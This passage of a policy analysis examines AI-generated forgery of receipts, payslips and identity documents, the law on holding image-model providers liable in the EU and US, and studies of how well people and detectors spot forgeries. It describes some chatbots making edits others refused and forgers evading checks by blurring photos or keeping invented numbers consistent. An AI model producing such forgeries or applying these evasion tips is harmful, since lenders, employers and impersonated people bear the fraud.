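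He concludes that the models reproduce a document's surface but not the marks of its manufacture, and that people may be overestimating the threat to careful checks. But he warns that a forger can submit a bad photo on purpose, because blur, compression and poor light hide the details an examiner needs. He also warns that a motivated forger can disguise the digital texture with other image-processing methods.

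Vinogradov's study is small and deliberately qualitative. It gives no success rates, includes no test against a bank's verification system, and relies partly on plastic cards with a generic hologram because he could not publish his own identity papers. It is also nearly a year old. In AI or Not's June audit, five models, all hosted by their developers, drew identity documents without noticeable defects. This suggests that the best hosted tools had surpassed what Vinogradov saw in January, at least in how the documents looked.

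His findings also apply unevenly across documents. Passports have security patterns that a model can spoil, but receipts and payslips sent as PDFs do not. Unstable text should slow a forger of those documents, but it is the weakness developers are working hardest to remove.

### Would a refused forger go elsewhere?

A refusal by ChatGPT delays an organised forger by a few minutes, because the forger can turn to other services. OnlyFake's buyers paid $15 in cryptocurrency for one picture, and the trade continued after the site closed. Frank on Fraud cites the document-checking firm Resistant AI, which found several similar services with more templates and more visitors than OnlyFake ever had. When the FBI and Dutch police seized VerifTools in August 2025, its operators announced a new address within days.

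The usual reply is that most people who pad an expense claim use the chatbot because it is already open, and submit the true receipt if it refuses. The sums support this for the employee with the dinner receipt. She stands to gain $36, and a specialist who charged OnlyFake's price would take 42% of it. She would also have to find the site, buy cryptocurrency and trust a criminal with her details. Spending an evening installing Qwen-Image isn't worth it for $36 either. But for the employee in AppZen's data who submitted 45 fakes of just under $50, the forgeries would cost $675 at $15 each and bring in more than $2,000.

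There is some evidence that easy tools draw in new fraudsters. Singal (2026) reports, in *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones*, that research by the identity-verification company Socure suggests AI is expanding fraud by consumers. If these people turned to fraud because it became easier, making it harder should deter some of them. However, Socure sells fraud prevention, and the same research points to offenders who exploit genuine identities, a kind of fraud that filters on forged documents would not affect.

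AppZen's figures can support either side, because they don't separate new cheats from people who used to fill in templates. A filter might stop the new cheats. The others have already changed tools readily and could return to templates, which are still available. Almost 30% of the fakes in May 2026 were still not AI-generated.

Research on other crimes is mildly encouraging. The criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder to commit, and found signs of displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27%, they found that crime also fell beyond the places or targets protected. Most of those measures protected physical places, though, and switching to another online tool is easier than moving to another street.

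Online piracy is a closer comparison, because its users are mostly ordinary people looking for something easy. The economist Brett Danaher and colleagues studied the effects of British court orders that made internet companies block pirate sites. Blocking only The Pirate Bay, in 2012, barely reduced piracy and didn't increase the use of paid services, since people went to other pirate sites. Blocking 19 sites in 2013, and 53 more in 2014, reduced piracy and increased the use of paid services. Many casual users gave up only when several easy alternatives were blocked at once.

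A user whom ChatGPT refuses can therefore turn most easily to another chatbot, and much less easily to an open-weight model. In Dismislab's test, Gemini and Grok made edits that ChatGPT had refused. A duty on one provider would mostly send its casual forgers to a rival, delaying each by a minute. The same duty on every popular app would leave them with template sites, Photoshop or a downloaded model.

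When a provider tightens its filter on receipts, an expense-software firm like AppZen could measure the effect by comparing the number of fakes per 10,000 claims in the months before and after, and checking whether other companies' watermarks became more common. If the rate fell and the other watermarks did not increase, the refused employees had mostly given up. The provider would have to announce the date of the change, which none does now.

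## A lender sues over a forged payslip

A prosecutor has to show what a provider knew or intended, but a civil court can make a company pay for harm it never intended. Suppose a man photographs his payslip and uses a commercial editing model to change the monthly pay from 2,100 to 3,900. Relying on the picture, a finance company lends him 30,000. He repays nothing and owns nothing worth seizing, so the company sues the provider. Few real lenders could prove whose model made the edit, but assume this one can because the watermark survived and the provider still has the account record.

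The lender has no contract with the provider, so it must rely on either product liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, or negligence, which covers harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. Both claims are difficult because the lender has lost only money.

### The new European directive

On 9 December 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive. Like the old law, it makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products even if they were careful. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither directive. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date.

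The Directive settles in the lender's favour that software is a product, whether the user installs it or uses it online, and that the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. But the content of a digital file is not a product, so the lender has to argue that the editor is defective, not the payslip.

The claim fails before a court reaches that argument. Article 5 gives the right to compensation to natural persons, and the lender is a company. An individual lender would fail too, because Article 6 covers only three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for work. An unpaid loan is none of these. The preamble confirms this by listing pure economic loss among the harms that should not trigger liability by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same conclusion for companies that sell AI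 agents, which will have to pay for injuries to people but not for lost money.

The lender's insurer can't claim for the loss under the Directive either. An insurer that has compensated an injured person can take over that person's claim, but one that covers a bad loan takes over only the lender's rights, and the lender has none under the Directive.

### The person whose name was on the payslip

Now suppose the borrower used the identity of a real nurse. He put his own photo on a picture of her identity card and altered a payslip to show her name. The lender demands €30,000 from her, a credit agency records the default, and her bank withdraws a mortgage offer. She pays a lawyer €1,500 to sort it out.

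She is a natural person, so she may claim, but the lawyer's bill and the lost mortgage are pure economic loss, which the preamble excludes along with privacy infringements. The rule on corrupted data doesn't help her either, because the forger altered a copy and her own files are intact.

She has a claim only if the affair makes her ill. The Directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, provided it affects her general health and could require treatment. It then covers losses from the illness, such as therapy costs and missed wages, and pain and suffering if her country's law compensates it. Her lawyer's bill results from the false debt rather than the illness, so she would still have to pay it herself.

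She would also have to prove that the editor was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the public at large is entitled to expect. A court must consider a product's foreseeable uses, including misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The preamble's examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the behaviour of children. A provider would argue that forgery resembles neither, and would cite another passage, on obvious malfunctions, that refers to "lawful and readily predictable" behaviour. The nurse could answer that the public, which includes people who never use the editor, may expect it to refuse to put a new face on an identity card. Under the preamble, a product can be defective because a third party can exploit a weakness in it, though the weakness mentioned there is in cybersecurity.

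If she won that argument, most of the remaining rules would favour her. The forger's crime would not reduce what the provider owed. The provider could not rely on its usage policy, since a warning doesn't make a defective product safe. It also could not easily argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, because AI or Not had told 14 vendors about it. A court could order the provider to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the provider refused. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, she would need to show only that a defect was likely. If the forger had used a retouching app, she could claim the full amount from either the app's maker or the developer of a defective model inside it.

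So the provider might have to pay for the nurse's therapy but not for clearing the false debt that made her ill.

### Late national laws

The Directive takes effect through national statutes, and many are late. Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public sign of progress.

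Germany has since caught up. The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October, according to *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026), and passed its new product liability law that month. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) explains that the German act explicitly covers apps, cloud services and AI systems. Austria finished consulting on its draft on 12 November but still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

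A directive binds states, and under the Court of Justice's case law a person normally can't enforce it directly against a private company. An Austrian nurse would therefore have to sue under the old statute. Judges would have to read that statute in line with the Directive as far as the statute's wording allows, and she might have a claim against the state for implementing the Directive late.

Image editors already on sale also stay under the old law. ChatGPT Images 2.6 came out on 4 November, five weeks before the new law's start date. But the Directive treats a substantially modified product as new, even if the modification is a software update, so a major upgrade would bring an existing editor under the new rules. Providers have been releasing major upgrades every few months.

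### Suing for fault in Germany and France

The Directive leaves other national liability rules in place, and these differ on whether a claimant can recover purely financial losses. Germany's Civil Code lists protected interests, including health and property but not wealth as such. The lender would therefore have to show that the provider harmed it intentionally in a way contrary to public policy, or broke a statute meant to protect people in the lender's position. The lender might cite the AI Act's marking duty, since the Act's preamble mentions fraud among the dangers of synthetic content. The court would still have to find that the legislators wanted to give lenders a right to sue, which would be a broad reading of a transparency rule.

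French law is more promising for the lender. The Civil Code obliges anybody whose fault causes damage to repair it, and doesn't exclude pure economic loss. The lender would need to show a fault and a causal link. If it checked every payslip with the provider's own detector and found nothing on this one because the provider had unlawfully failed to add a mark, it could argue that the breach led it to approve the loan. A lender that never looks for marks could not argue this, because a mark would not have changed its decision.

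In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have covered claims like this. It would have made it easier for companies and individuals to prove fault and causation in national courts, for any loss that national law recognises. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house. The new Product Liability Directive already covers physical damage of that kind when an AI system causes it, but it does not cover the lender's loss.

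### Is an image editor a product in America?

American product liability is mostly state law, so the lender's chances would depend on where it sued. Its first hurdle is that American courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical goods, a hurdle the EU has removed.

In the leading decision on AI, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son killed himself, having allegedly become obsessed with characters in its app. The company argued that software is not a tangible good, and on 21 May 2025 a federal court in Florida rejected its motion to dismiss, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The judge treated the app as a product where the complaint was about its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon,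 2025) describes the ruling as one of the first on that question. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) identifies the same focus on function and design in earlier litigation over social media addiction.

*Garcia* is a weak precedent, though. It was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, who refused that July to let the company appeal immediately. The parties then settled, so no appeal court considered the ruling, as scenarica points out in *The Warning Label*.

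OpenAI faces similar claims. Seven suits filed in California state courts in 2025 allege that ChatGPT caused or contributed to suicides, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state's Judicial Council assigned a judge to consider coordinating the product cases. A consolidated complaint summarised by the National Law Review alleges that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out with a "sycophantic design" and without adequate testing. In April 2026 a federal judge let a family continue its suit claiming that ChatGPT provoked a murder-suicide, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI had asked him to dismiss or pause the case because of a related one in state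 court, and he declined without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product.

The lender can use *Garcia* only if it frames its complaint as one about design. The lender would therefore allege that the editor changes salary figures on photographed payslips without any check, which describes a design choice. Alleging that the model produced a false payslip would sound like a complaint about content.

### A safer design and a foreseeable crime

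Courts in many states find a design defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. The American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers that summarises American law, adopted this test in its 1998 restatement of product liability.

The lender can point to a plausible alternative, a filter that refuses to change the amounts on photos of real payslips. The lender would try to show that a competitor uses such a filter, or that the provider had tested one and turned it off. The provider would call an expert to testify about how many honest people the filter turns away. The law calls for this kind of comparison, and the lender's argument might fail for a receipt but succeed for an identity card.

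Foreseeability is easy. A company that forbids fraud in its usage policy has obviously thought of it.

### Money lost by a stranger

The lender's biggest obstacle is the economic loss rule, under which American courts usually refuse negligence and product claims for purely financial harm. Much like EU law, the 1998 restatement limits product liability to injury, property damage and the losses that follow from them. The families suing OpenAI don't face this problem because they allege deaths and illness.

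One of the rule's best-known cases was also brought by a lender that had relied on false figures. In the 1920s, Ultramares lent money to a rubber importer after seeing a balance sheet certified by the accountants Touche. The importer was insolvent. In 1931 New York's highest court held that the accountants' negligence did not make them liable to the lender, though it could still sue for fraud. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Unlike Touche, an image provider doesn't vouch for the figures, and it is never told who will read the payslip.

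Banks have brought a closer version of this claim, suing to recover their fraud losses after criminals stole card numbers from businesses with poor security. Federal appeals courts rejected such negligence claims against the retailers BJ's Wholesale Club in 2008 and Schnuck Markets in 2018. In 2013 another appeals court let a claim continue against Heartland, a card processor, reasoning that under New Jersey law the banks were an identifiable group whose losses Heartland could foresee. The lender would rely on that case, but Heartland knew which banks' cards it handled, whereas an image provider could face claims from any lender, landlord or employer.

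### The forger's crime as the cause

Even if the economic loss rule didn't bar the claim, the provider would argue that the forger caused the loss. American courts often treat a deliberate crime as a superseding cause, which relieves earlier parties of liability. They make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a hotel that gives out a room key without asking for a name can't avoid liability by blaming the thief who used it.

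Whether an image editor resembles the hotel is a matter of judgment, since the hotel has a guest to protect while the provider has no relationship with the lender. New York's highest court considered a similar gap in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). It held that handgun makers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained guns a duty of care in marketing their products, because the makers, criminals and victims were too remotely connected and there were too many possible plaintiffs.

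The nurse would face the same difficulty. In 2003 South Carolina's Supreme Court rejected a claim against banks that had issued credit cards to an impostor, because the man he impersonated was not their customer. A federal court in Tennessee disagreed in 2007 and held that a card company must verify an application before opening an account. Since courts disagree about whether even the bank that opened the account owes this duty, they are unlikely to impose it on a software company, which is further removed from the victim.

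### Section 230 and the edited digit

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The protection doesn't cover material a service helped to create, because the statute defines a provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it.

An edited payslip has two authors in this sense. The borrower supplied the photo and chose the new figure, and the model drew the digits, matched the typeface and rebuilt the paper behind them. The best guide is a 2008 decision by the federal appeals court for the western states in a case against the flat-sharing site Roommates.com. The judges said that a website keeps its immunity if it corrects a user's spelling, but becomes responsible for an accusation if it removes the word "not" from a message saying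 that a named person did not steal something. Changing 2,100 to 3,900 is much more like removing the "not" than correcting spelling. The provider would reply that the website in the example acted on its own initiative, while the model did what the user asked, as a word processor does.

The lender's position seems better. The borrower sent the file privately, so the lender's loss didn't come from publication. The same court also held in 2021 that a claim about the design of Snapchat's speed filter did not treat Snapchat as a publisher. During a 2023 hearing about YouTube, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated material might fall outside Section 230's immunity, though his remark isn't binding. Section 230 therefore probably wouldn't defeat the lender's claim, and the economic loss rule is a more likely obstacle.

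### The AI LEAD Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, the bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them, to give companies an incentive to design for safety.

Under the bill, a plaintiff could sue for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous product, according to the bill-tracking service PolicyRisk. A breach of a safety law would count as a defect. The bill would apply to suits filed after it became law, even over earlier harm, and would give plaintiffs four years to file, according to the National Law Review.

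The lender would gain less than the nurse. The National Law Review lists individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General as those who could sue, and a finance company is not among them. A state attorney general could perhaps take up a pattern of forgeries. Any plaintiff would also have to show proximate cause, which again raises the argument about the forger's crime.

The bill gained cosponsors in March 2026, including Peter Welch, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent. In June, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent.

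The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That wording fits an agent that breaks into someone's network, but it would probably not cover document fraud, because a model that raises the salary on a payslip at a user's request does what the user intended.

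### Was the missing filter careless?

A negligence claim depends on what a careful provider would have done. Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. A precaution is owed if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking it, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. For a precaution that only reduces the risk, P × L becomes the expected loss that the precaution would prevent.

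This can be applied, with assumed numbers, to the filter on photographed payslips. A provider receives a million requests a year to change a figure on a payslip, and 2% of them, or 20,000, are forgeries. One forgery in ten, or 2,000 a year, obtains a loan that the lender would otherwise have refused. Some of these borrowers repay, so the average loss is $5,000 per loan, or $10 million a year.

The filter costs $1 million a year to build and run. It blocks 80% of the forgeries and 5% of the honest requests. The 49,000 honest people it turns away lose $10 each in time and trouble, or $490,000 in total, so the burden is $1.49 million.

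The benefit depends on how many of the refused forgers give up.

| Refused forgers who give up | Bad loans prevented | Loss prevented | Is the filter owed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 800 | $4 million | Yes |
| 20% | 320 | $1.6 million | Barely |
| 5% | 80 | $400,000 | No |

The break-even point is about 19%. Expert witnesses would therefore fight over displacement, on which the available evidence is poor.

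The formula also limits how strict the filter must be, because each extra step has to prevent more loss than it costs. Suppose a tighter setting catches 90% of forgeries but blocks 15% of honest requests. Even if half the refused forgers give up, it prevents only another 100 bad loans, worth $500,000, while annoying another 98,000 honest people at a cost of $980,000, so a provider that chose the looser setting was not careless.

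Economists would dispute using the $5,000 that a lender loses on an average bad loan as L, because the borrower now has most of that money and society as a whole is poorer by much less. The legal scholar William Bishop used this reasoning in 1982 to defend the rule against compensating pure economic loss. It is less persuasive for fraud than for, say, a road closure that sends one shop's customers to another, because few people would count a fraudster's gain as a benefit, and lenders pass their losses on to honest borrowers through higher interest rates.

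### Who should bear the loss

The argument for making providers pay for forgery is that it currently costs them nothing. A provider that loosens its filter gains customers, while lenders bear the losses. If providers had to pay, each could choose its own mix of filters, marks and account checks. A provider knows its system far better than a regulator does and could change the mix whenever forgers changed their methods, whereas a rule that prescribed one filter would become outdated with the next model.

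These sums wouldn't ruin a large provider. At the roughly 208 billion images a year that OpenAI's models now produce, paying the whole $10 million a year would cost less than a hundredth of a cent per image.

However, the provider would have little reason to spread the cost like that. All the liability comes from the million payslip edits, at an average of $10 each, but an edit sells for a few cents. The sensible commercial response would be to refuse every payslip, including the 980,000 honest requests. Liability lets the provider choose its safeguards, and it may choose to stop serving people whose business isn't worth the risk.

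The main argument against holding the provider liable is that it is badly placed to prevent the loss. The forger is already liable by law, but he has usually spent the money. The lender decides whether to rely on a photograph, and can confirm a salary with the employer or the applicant's bank. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that losses should fall on whoever can avoid them at the lowest cost. For a $30,000 loan, that is normally the lender. A lender that could recover every bad loan from a software company would also have less reason to check applicants' salaries.

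Courts can partly address this by reducing damages when the victim was also careless. If the provider were found 30% responsible for a $30,000 loss and the lender 70%, the lender would recover $9,000. Both would then have some reason to be careful, but they would have to litigate their shares of the fault.

A lender can also recover only if it can trace the forgery to a provider. If lenders can identify the provider in one case out of ten, that provider pays on average a tenth of the loss from each forgery, and its incentive to prevent forgeries shrinks in proportion. The providers that lenders can identify are the ones that mark their images. Unless marking is compulsory, liability would therefore punish companies that use robust watermarks and keep logs for six months, while competitors that mark nothing would stay anonymous.

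### Does product liability make products safer?

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that the benefits of product liability may not justify its costs for widely sold products. Manufacturers already have reasons to make such products safe, since customers avoid dangerous goods and regulators forbid them. Most victims have insurance, and lawyers and administration cost about a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim. Polinsky and Shavell found little sign in studies of small aircraft, cars and vaccines that lawsuits had reduced accidents.

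The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They thought the evidence was too weak to support such a broad conclusion, and pointed out that regulators and customers often learn of a danger through litigation. They also objected to judging the law by deterrence and compensation alone, because the law also gives an injured person the right to hold the responsible company to account. Polinsky and Shavell answered that a costly system needs better proof of its benefits than Goldberg and Zipursky had offered.

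Their argument fits document fraud only in part. Market pressure does little here, because the victim is not the customer. Somebody who buys a bad toaster warns other buyers, but a lender deceived by a forged payslip doesn't buy image edits, and strict filters don't appeal to the customers who do. Their point about litigation costs applies fully. A dispute over a $30,000 loan, with experts on filters, watermarks and causation, could easily cost more than the loan.

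Small aircraft provide a good test of whether people take more care when they can't sue the manufacturer. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents in small planes more than 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that the affected planes then became about 14% less likely to have an accident, largely because their owners flew less and differently. A lender that can't sue an AI company would probably also check payslips more carefully. The comparison isn't exact, because a pilot risks death, while a lender risks only a bad loan.

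The best evidence for holding providers liable comes from bars. In many American states, a bar that serves somebody who is already drunk must compensate the people he later injures, just as an image provider would have to pay for its customer's fraud. A systematic review published in 2011 found that deaths in alcohol-related crashes were lower where such laws applied, by a median of 6.4%. Liability for a customer's acts can evidently change a seller's behaviour. But a bartender can see that a customer is drunk, while an image provider can't tell from a payslip alone that its customer intends fraud.

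Holding suppliers liable can also discourage useful products that depend on them. In the 1990s, suits over failed jaw implants reached the companies that had supplied the plastic, and some of them stopped selling to implant makers. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that new patents for implants fell sharply as a result, while innovation in the plastics hardly changed. An image provider that faced claims over every forged document might likewise cut off the retouching apps and translation services that build on its API, long before it gave up its own chatbot.

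None of these studies concerns software or fraud, but they suggest that liability works best when the defendant can recognise the danger at the time and easily stop it. An image provider can often do both with identity cards, but seldom with payslips.

### Paying only after a warning

A narrower rule could make the provider liable only after it has been told about a forger. Suppose a lender sends the provider evidence on 1 May that one account has been used to make false payslips. The provider would owe nothing if it closed the account within three working days. If it did nothing and the account was used to make 12 more payslips that cost lenders $60,000, it would owe the $60,000.

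This approach avoids most of the objections to general liability. The provider no longer has to guess a user's purpose, its liability is limited to what one account does after a certain date, and honest customers notice no change. It would need legislation, because the economic loss rule would otherwise defeat the claim. It would also need a penalty for false reports, to deter people from getting a competitor's account closed with an invented complaint. But it helps only lenders who can trace a payslip to a provider, and it does nothing about a forger who makes one payslip and leaves.

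Another approach is a safe harbour, which protects companies that take specified precautions. Ohio passed one in 2018 that gives a business a defence against data breach lawsuits alleging inadequate security if it follows a recognised cybersecurity standard. An image provider could earn similar protection by refusing changes to listed identity documents, marking its output with an identifier, and letting lenders use its detector. Companies would know in advance what was expected of them, and courts wouldn't need to repeat the Hand calculation for every loan.

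But a safe harbour only benefits a company that would otherwise be liable. Ohio's businesses had something to gain because they faced plausible lawsuits over data breaches. An American image provider sued by a lender can already rely on the economic loss rule, and in Europe the Directive excludes the claim, so immunity would add almost nothing. Legislators would first have to create some liability, and liability after a warning is the obvious candidate. They would also need to revise the list of precautions regularly, because a provider that already qualified would have no reason to improve.

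Legislators can also divide a financial loss by formula instead of leaving it to the courts. Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to reimburse most consumers who are tricked into sending money to a fraudster, up to £85,000 a claim, with the sender's bank and the recipient's bank each paying half. Nobody has to prove that either bank was negligent. The scheme overrides the usual reluctance to compensate financial losses, and it works because each payment passes through two known banks that can see it and sometimes stop it.

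A forged payslip leaves no such trail. Charging providers by market share would make careful companies pay for careless ones and would collect nothing from people who run open-weight models at home. It could work for images whose marks identify the provider, if every large provider had to add them.

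## Lenders, insurers and employers that accept images as proof

A forged payslip may not be traceable to the tool that made it, but it always reaches someone who decides whether to pay. That person is often what Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented the loss at the least expense. Calabresi wanted to minimise the combined cost of harm and prevention, so his test doesn't depend on who behaved worse. If a lender can expose a false salary with a $10 inquiry, and a provider can prevent the fraud only by turning away thousands of honest customers, the loss should fall on the lender.

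In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test by asking which party is better placed to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, and to act on the answer. This test also usually points to the relying party, because a lender knows the size of the loan, its own past losses and what else the applicant has submitted, and a provider does not. But a relying party can avoid losses cheaply only if it has a cheap way to detect false documents, and looking at them is a poor way to do it.

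### Three loan reviewers and 134 forged files

*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 test of people who had worked in those jobs. The researchers started with 47 genuine PDFs, including bank statements, payslips and tax forms, that 12 banks, employers and other firms had issued to one of them. AI agents replaced his identity with those of three invented applicants and left every amount, date and balance unchanged, producing 134 forged files.

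Three freelancers each reviewed one package as they would for an ordinary loan. They knew the work was for research but not that anyone had altered the files. One reviewer left out two files, leaving 132 judgements, of which 115 were "Clear", 15 were "Suspicious" and two were "Insufficient information". When the researchers compared the stated concerns with the original documents, only 14 judgements (10.6%) contained a concern that matched a real edit.

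All 14 were about mismatched numbers. In nine, an account number differed between two parts of the same statement. In three, an applicant's taxpayer number differed between forms, and in two, a letter confirming a balance no longer matched the brokerage account. Nobody caught an edit by its appearance. Seven judgements mentioned savings statements that looked cropped or had odd backgrounds, but the genuine statements look the same. Three more files raised suspicion only because of genuine features, such as an account that really was empty.

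The editing process introduced these mismatches by accident, and the researchers knowingly left them in. Reviewers reported a real edit in 9 of the 23 files with a mismatch inside the file, but in only 5 of the 78 where they had to compare documents to find one. They reported none in the 31 files with no mismatch. A forger who used the same invented numbers throughout would have removed every clue that had helped the reviewers, though they might then have found others.

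The experiment is too small to give a detection rate for the profession. Each reviewer saw a different package, so differences in skill can't be separated from differences between packages. The packages contained no genuine files, so the experiment couldn't measure how often these reviewers would have accused an honest applicant. The reviewers earned $25 or $30 each, about 60 cents a file, and a lender's own staff might check more carefully. A lender might also have caught some of the forgeries later. Several of the researchers work for Scam.ai, which sells document-fraud detection, and one of them alone decided which concerns matched an edit. The result also may not apply to inflated salaries, because changing an amount, unlike changing a name, can make the arithmetic on a payslip wrong.

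### Forging a PDF without an image model

The researchers made these forgeries with coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, not with an image model. The agents called a tool that rewrites selected text inside a PDF and keeps the issuer's fonts and layout. Forgers can try this with less specialised tools. Peter Idziak, a mortgage attorney, says altering a Chase statement used to take a graphic designer, but now "I just put it into Claude, and it spits it out" (Sexton, 2026, *Fraudsters can now fake a loan estimate with AI, attorney warns*). He has also seen borrowers make up loan estimates, the offers they show a broker to get a better price.

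Duties written for image models would mostly not cover AI-made documents that contain no generated image. Filters on image requests never receive these files, and there is no generated image to carry a pixel watermark. The EU's marking duty excludes short sequences, which might include a new name on a bank statement. India's exclusion of pure text leaves the status of a PDF payslip unclear. OpenAI's rule against fraud applies because it covers all the company's services.

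The provider of a coding agent may have better evidence of fraud than the provider of an image editor. A request to put a new name, address and taxpayer number on 47 financial records is much harder to explain innocently than a request to change one figure in a photo. Lawmakers could use that evidence by defining the duty according to what the customer does to a document, whichever kind of model is used.

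### Receipts judged by eye

People do badly with receipts for a different reason: they distrust genuine ones. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed each of 136 members of the public ten genuine and ten AI-made photos of the kind people submit in small disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. The participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, and did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators. With receipts, they called 51.3% of the genuine ones synthetic and missed 29.1% of the synthetic ones. Thinking for longer didn't help, as the fastest fifth of answers were 72.0% correct and the slowest fifth 60.6%.

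An expenses clerk with those error rates who checked 10,000 claims, 50 of them forged, would catch about 35 of the forgeries and wrongly flag about 5,100 genuine claims. Real clerks don't do this because they expect almost every receipt to be genuine, while Tan and colleagues' volunteers knew that some of the pictures might be fake. The loan reviewers, who had no such warning, cleared 87% of their forged files. The documents and the people also differed, but expectations probably explain part of the difference in results, so telling staff to be more suspicious may mainly increase false accusations.

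All the synthetic receipts in that experiment were whole images generated from a description. People seem to do worse when a forger changes part of a genuine document. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can't Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports that researchers used OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 to change totals, dates and transaction numbers on more than 3,000 receipts and forms. Participants identified the fakes 50.1% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

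Software can check whether a receipt's figures add up, which people seldom do. In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) collected 935 AI-made receipts and 300 genuine ones, and compared 30 human judges with five general-purpose AI models. The people were better at noticing visual flaws but worse at picking out the fakes, because the strongest clue was arithmetic, such as subtotals that didn't match the items or tax that didn't match the rate. Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also effective and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the genuine receipts. Grok 4 caught nearly every fake but also flagged 90.3% of the genuine receipts, and Llama 4 Scout missed 89% of the fakes.

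These results should also be read with some caution. The fakes came from OpenAI's first GPT image model. Its successors are better at arithmetic, though The Atlantic still got a wrong state tax from Images 2.0. Every fake was a PNG file and every genuine receipt was a JPEG, so some of the models may have told them apart partly by file format. The corresponding author works for Scam.ai. Even a 2.3% error rate means about 230 false alarms among 9,950 accurate receipts.

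An edited receipt also starts with figures that add up. An employee who changes the total from $48 to $84 creates no arithmetic error if she or the model adjusts the items and tax to match.

AI models that only look at a picture make the opposite mistake to people. Tan and colleagues asked four models whether images were real. None rejected a genuine photo, but on average they identified only 5.9% of the images from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image as fake. The best model reached 90% accuracy on receipts, though, its strongest category, possibly because a model can check whether the text on a receipt makes sense.

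### Why one changed digit is hard to find

Specialised detectors look for the faint statistical traces that image generators leave in pixels. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested nine of these detectors in September on 27,000 AI-made or AI-edited document images and an equal number of genuine ones, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers, some of whom work for the Chinese search company Baidu, also trained their own detector on documents.

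| Forgeries | Accuracy of the nine existing detectors | Accuracy of the detector trained on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Photographed documents edited with Seedream 4.5 | 50–99% | 99.5% |
| Photographed documents edited with Qwen-Image-Edit | 50–82% | 97.3% |
| Documents drawn from a description by Nano Banana 2 | 46–66% | 60.5% |
| Photographed documents edited with Nano Banana 2 | 45–55% | 60.6% |
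| Electronic documents edited with Nano Banana 2 | 18–51% | 50.0% |

How well a lender can detect a forged image depends partly on which tool the forger used. A detector that recognises edits from ByteDance's Seedream almost perfectly may be useless on edits from Google's Nano Banana 2.

The result in the last row is bad for honest applicants. The detector was right about only 18% of an evenly mixed set. Even if it missed every forgery, it could have been right about only 36% of the genuine documents, so it must have called at least 64% of them AI-made. Fu and colleagues attribute such failures to training on camera photos, which look very different from bank statements downloaded as files. Most applicants send lenders downloaded files.

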